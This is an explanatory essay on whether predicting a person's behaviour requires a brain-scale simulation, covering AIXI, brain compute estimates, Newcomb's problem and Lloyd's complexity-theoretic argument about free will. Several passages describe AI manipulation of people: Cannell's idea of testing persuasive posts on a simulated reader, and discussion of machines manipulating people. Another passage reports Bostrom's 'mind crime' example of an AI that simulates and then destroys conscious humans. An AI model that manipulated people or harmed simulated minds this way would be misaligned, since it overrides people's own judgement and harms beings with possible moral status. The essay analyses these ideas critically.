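# Does predicting human behaviour ahead of time require simulating a brain? The argument and the compute estimates

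## What is being claimed, and what does it mean to predict or simulate a person?

Predicting a person's behaviour means working out what they will do before they do it. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a fully reliable prediction requires a simulation of the person about as detailed as a brain, because no formula or other shortcut gives the answer sooner. If they are right, such a prediction needs at least as much computing power as a brain has.

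In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, the physicists Krumm and Müller (2021) imagine trying to predict what a man will make for breakfast. John Smith is a talented and emotional cook who chooses each morning from thousands of dishes. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he thinks of his travels in Vietnam and makes pho. Someone wants to know by dawn which dish he will choose. To make the prediction as easy as they can, Krumm and Müller assume that physics is deterministic and computable, and that John stays at home all night. A machine around his home scans everything inside with perfect accuracy, including John's brain and body, and a very powerful computer then calculates what will happen there.

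Nobody knows beforehand how long the computer will take, so the forecasters lock it in a safe right after the scan. If it finishes before breakfast, they can tell John what he is about to cook. If it finishes later, they can only open the safe and show him that the answer followed from the state of his flat the night before. Krumm and Müller are interested in free will, and they think the delay doesn't matter for that question. They conjecture that a successful prediction must typically contain a copy of John's thoughts, however long it takes. But a forecaster who wants to act on the answer needs it before John starts cooking.

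The idea behind the scanner is two centuries old. In 1814 the French mathematician Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can analyse all of it. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers call it Laplace's demon. Laplace made no exception for people, because he believed that even the freest will needs a motive to determine it. His model was astronomy, where Clairaut had used "immense calculations" to predict when Halley's comet would return in 1759. But Laplace gave his intelligence unlimited capacity and supposed that a single formula would cover everything from the largest bodies to the lightest atom, so he had no reason to ask how much calculation a prediction takes or whether it would be ready in time.

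### The claim, premise by premise

Set out in order, the claim runs as follows. An "agent" here is any person, organisation or machine that pursues goals.

1. A capable agent needs to know what people will do before they do it.
2. Brains have no closed-form solution, meaning a formula that gives the state at any time without computing the states in between.
3. Without such a formula, only step-by-step simulation works.
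4. The simulation must be about as detailed as a brain.
5. So the agent needs at least a brain's worth of computing, and more to run ahead of events.

According to premise 2, brains lack the kind of shortcut that works for a savings account. At 3 per cent interest, 1,000 euros grow in twenty years to 1,000 × 1.03²⁰, or about 1,806 euros, and nobody has to work out the balance for each year in between. Another kind of shortcut is coarse-graining, which replaces many small parts with a few summary variables that follow simpler rules. Krumm and Müller give the example of a gas planet, whose orbit can be approximated well with Kepler's laws, without tracking its gas molecules.

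Parts of the claim appear plainly in Jacob Cannell's *Dreams of AIXI* (2010), a post on an internet forum about rationality and AI. Cannell treats simulation as the core of intelligence, and a comment on the post adds that fully predicting any physical system requires fully simulating it.

The premises can fail for different reasons. Premise 1 depends on why a capable agent would have to simulate people, and on whether a prediction holds once the person hears it and can react. Premises 2 and 3 depend on whether step-by-step simulation is the only way left when there is no formula. Two bodies of evidence bear on premise 4. The first concerns chaos in the brain, where tiny errors grow into large ones and may make a simulation fail at any practical level of detail. The second concerns methods that simulate no brain, and covers how far ahead signals from the brain or body reveal an action and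 how well models built from records of behaviour predict what people do.

Premise 5 is really the conclusion, and it raises both theoretical and numerical questions. The theoretical question is whether anyone has proved that a predictor cannot reach a decision faster than the person who makes it. The numerical questions are how much computing power the brain has and whether a computer with that much power could simulate one. Researchers estimate the brain's computing power from its neurons and synapses, and make separate estimates from the retina, the brain's energy budget and its internal communication.

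Whether prediction requires simulation matters to several debates. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) studied the brain's computing power to help forecast when AI will match people at various tasks. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that people whom no machine can predict are also harder for a machine to manipulate. The question also matters morally. Yudkowsky (2008) warned in *Nonperson Predicates* that the model that best predicts a person may itself be a person, and Linssen and Koene (2025) note in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that simulating a whole brain raises questions of moral status. Cannell was interested in the argument that we probably live in a simulation, which he thought was much stronger if every advanced intelligence has to run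 simulations in order to think.

### Exact prediction, distributional prediction and horizon

An exact prediction names the act, word or neural state that will occur, with no error allowed. "John will make the cranberry omelette" is an exact prediction about the dish. "John will crack the first egg with his left hand at four minutes past seven" is also exact but much more detailed, and a forecaster could easily get the first right and the second wrong.

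A distributional prediction gives a probability to each thing the person might do, such as 30 per cent for the omelette, 10 per cent for the pho, and the rest spread over the other dishes. Refuting it generally takes a long run of mornings. The forecast is well calibrated if John makes the omelette on about three in ten of the mornings for which it gave 30 per cent. A well-calibrated forecast can still be crude, because somebody who counted last year's omelettes and forecast the same share every night would also be well calibrated, as long as John kept his habits. A better forecaster would go up to 90 per cent on the eve of John's late wife's birthday and down to 5 per cent when there were no eggs in the house.

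Premise 1 doesn't specify which kind of prediction a capable agent needs. Premises 2 to 4 are easiest to read as claims about exact prediction, because they concern what it takes to find out which outcome will actually happen.

The horizon is the time between the prediction and the event, and calling someone "predictable" means little without specifying it. Ten seconds before breakfast, a forecaster can look through the kitchen window and see the maple syrup on the counter. Ten hours before, that evidence does not exist yet. Over ten years, John may move or stop eating eggs.

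How far ahead the weather can be predicted depends on the kind of prediction. According to Heninger and Johnson, large simulations of the atmosphere do fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from the local historical climate. The climate record gives a distributional prediction. It can't be used to predict whether it will rain on a particular Tuesday next spring, but the share of wet days it gives for the season is about as good a year ahead as a week ahead, as long as the climate holds steady.

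### Simulations, emulations and learned models

A simulation computes a system's successive states from a model of its parts. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what it would take to copy a brain into software, write the basic scheme like this:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t, for example the voltage of every neuron. I is the input, such as light reaching the eyes. The rule f turns the present state and the input into the next state, and g picks out the output O, the part an outsider can observe. The computer applies f repeatedly, each time getting the state a moment later. To predict what John does at seven o'clock, it calculates the state at every moment of the night.

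An emulation is a simulation of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. A simulation of a typical human brain would not help predict John's breakfast, because it would have no memories of a Canadian wife. Sandberg and Bostrom also require an emulation to match the original internally, which means its update rule must correspond to f, so that similar behaviour has similar causes. Noise and chaos may eventually make the copy and the original behave differently, but the emulation still succeeds if it stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same disturbances. If the emulated John makes pho on the morning when the real John makes the omelette, the emulation may still be good, even though it was wrong as an exact prediction.

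A brain-scale simulation represents the neurons and synapses of a whole human brain, whether or not it copies a particular person's brain. Nobody has yet emulated a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes work on the human brain as being at the proof-of-concept stage, with human-scale simulations serving mainly to test whether the hardware can run them.

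A learned model, by contrast, is a statistical model fitted to records of a person's behaviour, and it doesn't represent any of their neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. They explain that a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. They call the diary model a "simulation" because they use that word for any model that reproduces outputs without the inner causes. Under the narrower definition above, it is a learned model rather than a simulation, because it doesn't simulate any part of the writer's brain.

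Simulations also differ in their level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Neurons that fire, and the changing states of their synapses |
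| 5 | In addition, ion channels, currents and voltages in the cell membrane |
| 6 | In addition, concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic products |
| 7–9 | In addition, proteins, the complexes they form and their places in the cell |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Software that imitates an old computer shows why the choice of level matters. It can run the old programs by tracking the bits in the machine's memory and processor, without tracking the electric currents that carried them. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain, too, has some level below which the details stop mattering to behaviour, but they leave open which level that is. In an informal poll at their 2007 Oxford workshop, most participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two hoped to get by with less detail, and two thought that levels 8 or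 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll records the opinions of a handful of invited experts at the time and doesn't establish which level is enough. Based on their answers, "about as detailed as a brain" in premise 4 usually means level 4 or finer.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Level 4 is the level of neurons, the cells that carry the brain's fast signals. A human brain has about 86 billion of them. In Carlsmith's description, a neuron receives signals on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends signals to other neurons along a single fibre, the axon. When incoming signals push the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and charged atoms flow in. This produces a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels down the axon.

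The axon ends at synapses, tiny gaps where it meets other neurons. There the spike can release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. The typical size of this effect is the synapse's weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the gap, which is one way a brain learns.

Each neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ (10¹⁴ is a hundred trillion). Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but Carlsmith puts the average at 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, mainly because spikes use energy and the brain does not have enough to sustain many more. That average is less certain than the number of neurons, and several of the experts he consulted used figures of up to 10. Neurons also influence one another in slower, more diffuse ways, such as through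 chemicals that act on whole groups of cells. A model of only spikes and synapses leaves these out.

### Computing steps, seconds and FLOP/s

Suppose the scan of John's flat takes place at eleven in the evening, dawn comes at five and John starts to cook at seven. A simulation that moves forward one millisecond at a time needs 28.8 million steps to cover the eight hours between the scan and the cooking. The number of steps is the same on every computer, but the time they take depends on the computer's speed. At 1,000 steps a second, the simulation runs in real time and finishes at seven, just as John starts to cook. To finish by dawn, it must cover the same eight hours in six, at about 1,333 steps a second.

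The slowdown factor is the number of seconds of computer time needed to simulate one second. It is 1 for the machine that keeps pace and 0.75 for the one that is ready at dawn. With a slowdown factor of 10, the answer arrives three days after breakfast. Premise 5 requires more than a brain's worth of computing because a simulation that only keeps up with the person gives no warning. "No fewer steps" also doesn't mean "no sooner", because a computer that takes every step the brain takes can still finish first if it takes them faster.

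Each time step takes a great deal of arithmetic, because the computer has to update every part of the model. A computer's speed at arithmetic is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The number of operations needed to simulate a second of brain activity depends heavily on the level of detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at level 3 to 10⁴³ at level 10. Arithmetic speed is only one of the things a simulation needs. Carlsmith points out that the computer must also store the model's state and move data to the right place quickly enough, or its arithmetic units will stand idle.

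## Why would a capable agent have to simulate people?

The fullest argument that intelligence requires simulation starts from AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computer program that would have produced exactly the observations it has received. It runs these programs forward to see what each produces next, then picks the action with the highest expected reward.

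Many programs fit any record, so AIXI gives each one a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight. Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed in John Smith's kitchen, one 1,000 bits long and the other 1,003. The shorter program predicts the omelette and the longer one predicts the pho. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives the omelette a probability of 8/9, or about 89 per cent. The real AIXI would weigh infinitely many programs in the same way.

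In *Dreams of AIXI*, Cannell describes intelligence as the capacity to model and predict one's environment. AIXI does this as well as anything could, and it works by running programs, so he concludes that intelligence is simulation. He sees human thought as an approximation of the same process that takes less computation. He notes that engineers first imagine a new computer, then test it in increasingly detailed computer models, and finally build prototypes. As minds become more powerful, he expects their simulations to become nearly as detailed as the real world, including the conscious people in it. He argues that a future intelligence that wanted to understand our period deeply would have little choice but to simulate us.

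Cannell told a sceptical reader that if he had a perfect simulation of that reader, he could try out millions of possible posts on it and publish the one that changed the reader's mind. He thought human intelligence had evolved partly to simulate people in this way, because someone who can do it accurately can move them around like chess pieces.

### From AIXI to agents that pay for computing

Several readers objected that nobody could ever run AIXI. It is uncomputable, partly because some programs never stop and no general method can identify all of them. A computable version tries only programs up to a fixed length and running time, but it is far too slow to be practical. Even at 300 bits, the length of about 37 characters of text, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different strings to try, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

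Cannell agreed. He called AIXI "a dumb algorithm" and said that mammal brains already do much better for the computing they use. He valued AIXI as a limit that practical methods approach, and compared it to the most accurate method in computer graphics, which traces individual particles of light. Graphics programmers look for methods that use less computing and lose as little accuracy as possible.

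But those faster methods save work by leaving out most of the particles, so an approximation to AIXI might save work by leaving out most of the simulation. AIXI itself has no reason to save work, because its weights penalise programs for their length but not for their running time. A short program that computes the whole history of the universe up to John's breakfast can outweigh a slightly longer one that works out the dish from his shopping list in a second. An agent with limited compute would prefer to use the shopping list. AIXI simulates in such detail partly because it has unlimited compute, so we can infer little from it about what efficient agents must do.

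Cannell imagined real agents using a range of methods, from detailed physical simulations to statistical models learned from data, rather than simulating everything in detail. He thought simulating chaotic systems such as the weather very accurately would waste computation. An agent could instead run its simulation of history many times with different random events to see how things usually turn out, which is called distributional prediction. He wanted to save high fidelity for human brains, because people and computers have so much influence on what happens next.

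Cannell treats minds differently because of what he calls scale separation. A system has it if the details stop mattering below some level, as they do below a computer's software. Sandberg and Bostrom only assumed that the brain has such a level. Cannell argues that it must, because a brain couldn't compute reliably if every molecular disturbance changed the result. He places that level at the synapses, which he estimates store about 10¹⁵ bits. He expects that once people understand the mind's algorithms, a computer only slightly more complex than a brain could simulate one fairly accurately.

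Cannell also thinks that anything much coarser will fail. He says simulations of an intelligent system stay very vague until they reach the level of its software, then suddenly become almost perfect. His point about reliability gives a reason to ignore molecules (unless chaos in the brain makes them matter), but no reason to think that every synapse matters to every prediction. Even software sometimes has a shortcut. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes a million steps, but anyone who knows what it does can get the answer, 500,000,500,000, from the formula n(n + 1)/2. Cannell cites complexity theorems to argue that, in general, nothing predicts a program faster than running it, but those theorems are about arbitrary programs, so they don't rule out a shortcut for the particular one a forecaster wants to predict.

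### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

One of Cannell's readers asked why anybody would want to know everything a program will do. With a chess program, it may be enough to know that it will follow the rules and win. Cannell answered that a perfect copy of the program would let him build a better one that always beat it. A copy is useful for that. If the program always plays the same move in the same position, its opponent can try one line after another against the copy until something works. But chess programs have beaten people for decades without simulating anyone's brain, by looking for moves that are strong whatever the opponent replies.

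The same reader pointed out that programmers often understand and correct a program without running it. Cannell replied that proving what a program will do for every possible input is much harder than predicting what it will do for one. That is often true, but some general facts are easy to establish. For example, if a chess program correctly checks each move against the rules before playing it, we can tell without simulating a game that it will never make an illegal move.

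A recent version of the chess example appears in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It. A person playing against Stockfish 17, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves, because that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish. Although the moves determine the result, the person can predict the winner with great confidence from knowing that Stockfish is trying to win and is much better at chess.

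This kind of shortcut works when a person's goals or habits determine what the forecaster wants to predict. John wants breakfast and can cook, so he will almost certainly have eaten by nine, which is all a neighbour needs to know if she is waiting for the kitchen to be free. But she couldn't predict from this that he will make an omelette, because pho would satisfy him just as well.

### Steering instead of foreseeing

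An agent can also avoid hard predictions by watching what happens and responding. Readers made this point in reply to Heninger and Johnson, who argue that chaos limits what even a superintelligence can foresee. One reader observed that people can't predict the weather a month ahead, but have found ways to handle whatever comes. An expert pinball player can't calculate the ball's whole path, so they try to keep it where the flippers can control it. For this reader, intelligence means making the outcomes you want likely, and predicting the path is only one way to do that.

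The same holds for dealing with people. A negotiator makes an offer, watches the reaction and adjusts the next one, so she doesn't need to know in January what the other side will say in March. A good guess about the next few minutes is often enough. If she can't predict something she needs to know, she may be able to choose a plan that works either way.

Steering still involves prediction, though over a shorter horizon. The negotiator must have some idea of what a better offer will do, and she has to keep observing. Another reader in the same discussion noted that a controller can no longer steer a chaotic system after losing contact with it. If a manipulator's influence needs constant correction, a few weeks alone in the countryside might wear it off. People can also resist, and make themselves harder to steer by basing some choices on a coin toss. Some situations allow no correction, as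 when the negotiator can make only one written offer and the other side will accept or refuse it.

### From an accurate model to a simulated person

Yudkowsky's argument in *Nonperson Predicates* starts from the history of astronomy and doesn't rely on AIXI. Early astronomers described the planets' paths with combinations of circles. After the discovery of the law of gravity, later astronomers could calculate from moment to moment where a simplified version of each planet would go. These models were so accurate that unexplained deviations in the orbit of Uranus led to the discovery of Neptune. Yudkowsky argued that an AI looking for the most accurate model of the people around it would likewise be likely, though not certain, to end up with a simulation detailed enough to be a person.

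The astronomers did simulate the planets, but they could reduce each one to little more than a mass with a position and a velocity. Their success shows that step-by-step simulation can be very accurate, but not that an accurate simulation has to be about as detailed as the thing it represents.

Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses models of an aeroplane to illustrate why more accuracy takes more detail. A rough model might include only the plane's approximate shape, its mass and the power of its engines. A model good enough for engineers also has to include the flow of air over the wings and the forces on the fan blades. But how much detail a model needs depends on what the forecaster is asking as well as on how accurate the answer must be. An engineer who wants to know whether a wing will hold needs the more detailed model, while someone who wants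 to know when the plane will land would do better with the timetable and the wind forecast than with a perfect model of the fan blades.

These writers were mainly worried about harm to the simulated people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this danger "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, cites his example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. Bostrom says an AI could do this, possibly with trillions of conscious simulations, but he doesn't argue that it would have no other way to learn psychology.

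Yudkowsky considered the objection that an efficient model would contain abstractions and probabilities, and so would not be conscious. He replied that nobody knows this. He proposed a safeguard called a "nonperson predicate", a test that identifies some models as definitely not people and can return "don't know" for the rest. Arbital also allows that an efficient model might use a probability distribution over many possible states of a person without representing one exact human. With infinite computing power, the best models would almost certainly simulate many versions of the person, but nobody knows how close to that limit a real machine would have to come before it did the same. A serious possibility that a model would simulate people is reason enough for caution about harm. It is not enough to establish a minimum computing requirement, which also depends on no model using less compute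 being adequate, and none of these texts establishes that.

### Predicting the very word

By 2023, the debate had moved to GPT language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people have written. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting someone can be harder than being that person. He was replying to some people's claim that such a model could never become more intelligent than the writers it learned from. Suppose a writer multiplies the primes 53 and 61 and writes "3,233, 53, 61", with the product first. This takes one multiplication, but a reader who has seen only 3,233 has to factor it to predict the rest, and factoring becomes far harder than multiplying as the primes get longer.

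In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone makes up a string of nonsense words ending with "mongo". He imagined a mind that, after hearing the earlier words and perhaps reading everything the speaker had posted online, could give "mongo" a 20 per cent chance of coming next. That would take extraordinary ability, even though the speaker said the word without effort. But he doubted that this mind would work mainly by becoming a copy of the speaker, just as someone who predicts how a piece of flint will break doesn't do so by behaving like flint. On this view, predicting a person very well could take more intelligence than the person has and still not involve simulating their brain.

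The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that the difficulty of getting a perfect score is little evidence of how hard it is to do reasonably well. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message and chooses at random still wins a third of the time.

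Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, argued that a predictor with limited resources would not devote much effort to made-up words or random slips, which he compared to lottery numbers. Systematic mistakes are more worth predicting, and he thought the simplest way to predict them was often to reproduce the process behind them. That process may be small. If a child always forgets to carry when adding, a teacher can predict that 27 + 15 will come out as 32 by doing the sum with the same mistake. This simulates the faulty procedure without simulating the child's neurons. As a reader commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, prediction doesn't always need simulation, but the more a prediction has to reveal about its subject, the more it must resemble a simulation.

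The claim that prediction requires simulation is made most strongly in discussions of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a player who faces an extremely good predictor. The player can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the open one. According to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, people predict one another successfully every day, but some choices could be predicted with high accuracy only by simulating the person with almost all their memories and inclinations. Accuracy of 99.99 per cent seems to require a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts and surroundings, according to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), because the choice might depend on whether an old memory happens to surface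 or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation.

Simulating people is a plausible requirement for predicting every player in Newcomb's problem almost without error, but the problem works with a much less accurate predictor. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose the player treats their own choice as evidence of what was predicted. Taking only the closed box is then worth R × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking only the closed box is better whenever R is above 0.5005. A predictor that did slightly better than a coin toss could create the same incentive by sorting players into types, without simulating anyone's thoughts.

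The argument therefore depends mostly on the demand for exact prediction. An agent that must predict the exact dish, word or choice every time can't ignore the stray memory or the broken pencil, so detailed simulation starts to look unavoidable. If it needs only good probabilities, it can average over such accidents. None of these writers shows that a capable agent generally needs more than good probabilities. Cannell's persuader could estimate from past readers that one post has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding and another 45 per cent, and send the first. A perfect simulation might find a post that was certain to work on a particular reader. That improvement would matter most if the persuader had only one attempt and a great deal depended on that reader's answer.

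## Is it proved that a decision cannot be predicted faster than it is made?

A forecaster who does need an exact prediction also needs it before the decision is made. In *A Turing test for free will* (2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd argued that nobody can count on getting one that early. People feel free even if the laws of physics determine everything they do, he argued, because neither they nor anyone else can find out what they will decide with less effort than the decision itself takes. His proof shows that no single method can predict every possible decision-maker without sometimes taking more steps than the decision-maker does. This is narrower than his explanation, which would strongly support premise 5, that predicting a person takes at least a brain's worth of computing, if it were true of every decision.

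### Decisions as computations

Lloyd assumes that decision-making obeys the laws of physics and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. This lets him replace each decision-maker, or "decider", with a Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer. As Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) describe it in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, the machine has a limited number of internal states, a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that stands over one cell at a time. At each step the head reads the symbol under it, and fixed rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which state comes next. When the machine reaches its halting state, the tape holds the result.

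For example, a machine with the states "even" and "odd" can check whether a row of 1s has an even number of them. It starts in "even", moves one cell to the right at each step and switches state whenever it reads a 1. At the first blank cell it writes "yes" if it is in "even" and "no" otherwise, then halts. For a row of five 1s, it takes six steps and writes "no". According to the widely accepted Church-Turing thesis, Turing machines can compute anything that any other reasonable kind of computer can, though they may need more steps.

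Lloyd considers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether John Smith will make the omelette. He gives each decider a number d and each question a number k. He also uses universal Turing machines, which can run any other Turing machine given its description, much as an ordinary computer can run any program.

Lloyd's first result adapts Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem). He concludes that no single method can tell, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will reach a decision and what it will be. But the proof sets no time limit on deciders, and most real decisions have a deadline, such as the point after which a dog that has not fled has to fight.

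Lloyd therefore gives each decider a limit of T steps, where T grows with the lengths of d and k, and counts a decider that hasn't answered by then as having said no. A predictor can always find the answer eventually by running the decider until it answers or reaches the limit. The remaining question is whether a faster method can always find it within T steps.

### The table and its diagonal

Let f(d, k) be the answer that decider d gives to question k within T steps. Lloyd puts all these answers in a table with a row for each decider and a column for each question. The top left corner of the table might look like this:

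| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The diagonal from the top left to the bottom right contains f(1, 1), f(2, 2) and f(3, 3), which are yes, no and yes. A new decider g answers each question k with the opposite of f(k, k), so its answers are no, yes and no. It differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2 and from decider 3 on question 3, so it can't be any of them.

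With three deciders this is no problem, since g could be a fourth. But Lloyd's full table has a row for every decider. Suppose some method could compute any entry f(d, k) within T steps. Then g could also answer within the limit, by using that method to find f(k, k) and reversing the result. So g would have its own row, say row 1,000.

What does decider 1,000 answer to question 1,000? Its answer is the entry in row 1,000 and column 1,000. But by definition g gives the opposite of that entry, so it answers yes if it answers no, and no if it answers yes. This is impossible, so no method can compute every entry within T steps. (Lloyd's sketch ignores the few extra steps g needs to copy the question's number and reverse the answer, but a full proof can deal with those.)

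The argument comes from a 1965 paper by the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. According to Computational Complexity's obituary *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026), the paper gave the field of computational complexity its name and defined the classes researchers use to sort problems by how long they take to solve. Its main result, now called the time hierarchy theorem, is that computers given enough extra time can solve problems they couldn't solve within the original limit.

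The theorem also puts an upper limit on the extra time forecasters need. Lloyd says that g takes at most about T² steps, which is a trillion when the limit T is a million. Stearns and F. C. Hennie soon found a much more efficient way for a universal machine to run other machines. Zwirn and Delahaye explain that it slows them down only by a logarithmic factor. For a million steps that factor is about 20, so the universal machine needs roughly 20 million steps, times a constant that depends on the machine it is running. A general predictor that works by running the decider would therefore be slower than the decider, but not hopelessly slow.

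### Every possible decider or one person

The theorem rules out a method that is fast for every decider and every question, but a forecaster might still be able to quickly predict one person on most questions. Lloyd himself says that you can predict some deciders all the time and all deciders some of the time, but not all decisions all the time.

He also gives an example of an easy case. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife knew all along what he would order. She could remember his previous lunches, so she didn't have to repeat his deliberations.

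Lloyd's more careful statement of the result is that a general method of prediction must *sometimes* take longer than the decider. He overstates this when he writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider, and that "You can't short cut the decision making process." Elsewhere he claims that this holds "on average", which the proof doesn't establish. Krumm and Müller also overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that prediction "typically" takes more time than the decision.

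A minimum number of steps doesn't make sense for a single decision. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for producing one particular result is always something like "print" followed by the result. If John is going to make the omelette tomorrow, the program "print omelette" predicts it almost instantly. The forecaster's difficulty is knowing which program to write, and the number of steps doesn't measure that. The same goes for any finite list of decisions. If John has 10,000 breakfasts ahead of him, a program containing the right list of 10,000 dishes could predict each of them by looking it up. The time hierarchy theorem avoids this problem only because its table is infinite, and no program can contain an infinite list.

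The proof also depends on an unusual decider, one that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite. To do this, John would have to complete the forecasters' entire calculation about himself before making breakfast, then cook something other than what it predicted. Someone who simply hears the forecast can defy it much more easily. We therefore learn little from this decider about how hard it is to predict someone who just wants breakfast.

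Some problems are hard in general but often easy in practice. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Lance Fortnow's *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) notes that good software can still solve, or nearly solve, many of the cases that come up in practice. Fortnow makes a similar point about Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out what an arbitrary program computes, although programmers still know what most well-designed programs do.

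A brain isn't a well-designed program and may be more like the neural networks used in machine learning, which Fortnow says we can mostly study only through their inputs and outputs. That makes it hard to find out how a brain reaches a decision, but Lloyd's wife predicted his order from inputs and outputs alone.

Some people's decisions might still have no shortcut, but failing to find one would be weak evidence of that, as a recent result in complexity theory illustrates. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some way of setting n variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Researchers then used it to derive many other results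 about which problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. The proof gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Lloyd's theorem can't be overturned in this way, because Hartmanis and Stearns proved the result it rests on. But the claim that John's choices have no shortcut would be a conjecture, like the exponential-time hypothesis, and nobody has stated it precisely enough to test.

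### Steps and seconds

In his proof, Lloyd measures time in computational steps, as computer scientists usually do, but a forecaster cares about seconds. A predictor that takes 20 times as many steps as the decider can still finish first on fast enough hardware.

Lloyd acknowledges this early in the same paper, where he imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than real time and reaches the decision before the brain does. He says this would be demoralising. Krumm and Müller, by contrast, cite Lloyd's argument as a reason to fear that their simulation of John would finish only after he had chosen his breakfast. That might well happen if their computer were too slow, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

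The parts of a computer are much faster than the parts of a brain. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and in that time a processor running at 3 gigahertz goes through 3 million cycles. But the brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once, while a processor can do only a limited number of things in each cycle. If each processor could update one neuron per cycle, updating every neuron once a millisecond would take about 29,000 processors, not counting the work of updating the synapses. Fast parts make it possible for a simulation to run faster than a brain, but whether it does depends on how much work the simulation involves and how many processors can share it.

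Unlike outside predictors, people predicting their own decisions can't switch to faster hardware. Lloyd considers a universal decider that can both make decisions and answer questions about its own future decisions. The same diagonal argument shows that it can't always answer such questions within the time limit. He concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself. This part of his argument fits his purpose best, since he was trying to explain why our own decisions seem open to us. He adds that a decision can remain open in this sense even if a neuroscientist watching the person's brain signals correctly predicts it first. But people can sometimes predict their own decisions without simulating themselves, as Lloyd could have done with his lunch order by remembering what he always ordered.

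By the linear speed-up theorem, for any Turing machine that takes f(n) steps on an input of n symbols, another machine gives the same answers in about εf(n) + n steps, where ε can be any positive number, however small. For example, if a machine takes a million steps to answer a question 1,000 symbols long, the faster machine with ε set to one tenth takes about 101,000.

It does this by packing a block of neighbouring symbols into a single new symbol. In the usual construction, six steps of the new machine reproduce as many of the old machine's steps as there are symbols in a block, so blocks of 60 make it ten times as fast. The new machine is also much more complicated. If the old one used only 0 and 1, a block of 60 can take 2⁶⁰ different forms, so the new machine needs more than a billion billion symbols and rules for handling all of them. Each step does more work, which may be why *The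 Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes applying the theorem as "cheating somewhat".

Whether or not this counts as cheating, the theorem shows that Lloyd's informal claim is false if "effort" means steps. For any one decider that needs many more steps than its question has symbols, there is a machine that predicts all its answers in a tenth of the steps. This doesn't contradict the time hierarchy theorem, because the faster machine predicts only that one decider. The faster machine also has its own row in the table, so a general predictor would have to predict its answers at least as fast as it produces them.

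### Predictors that make mistakes

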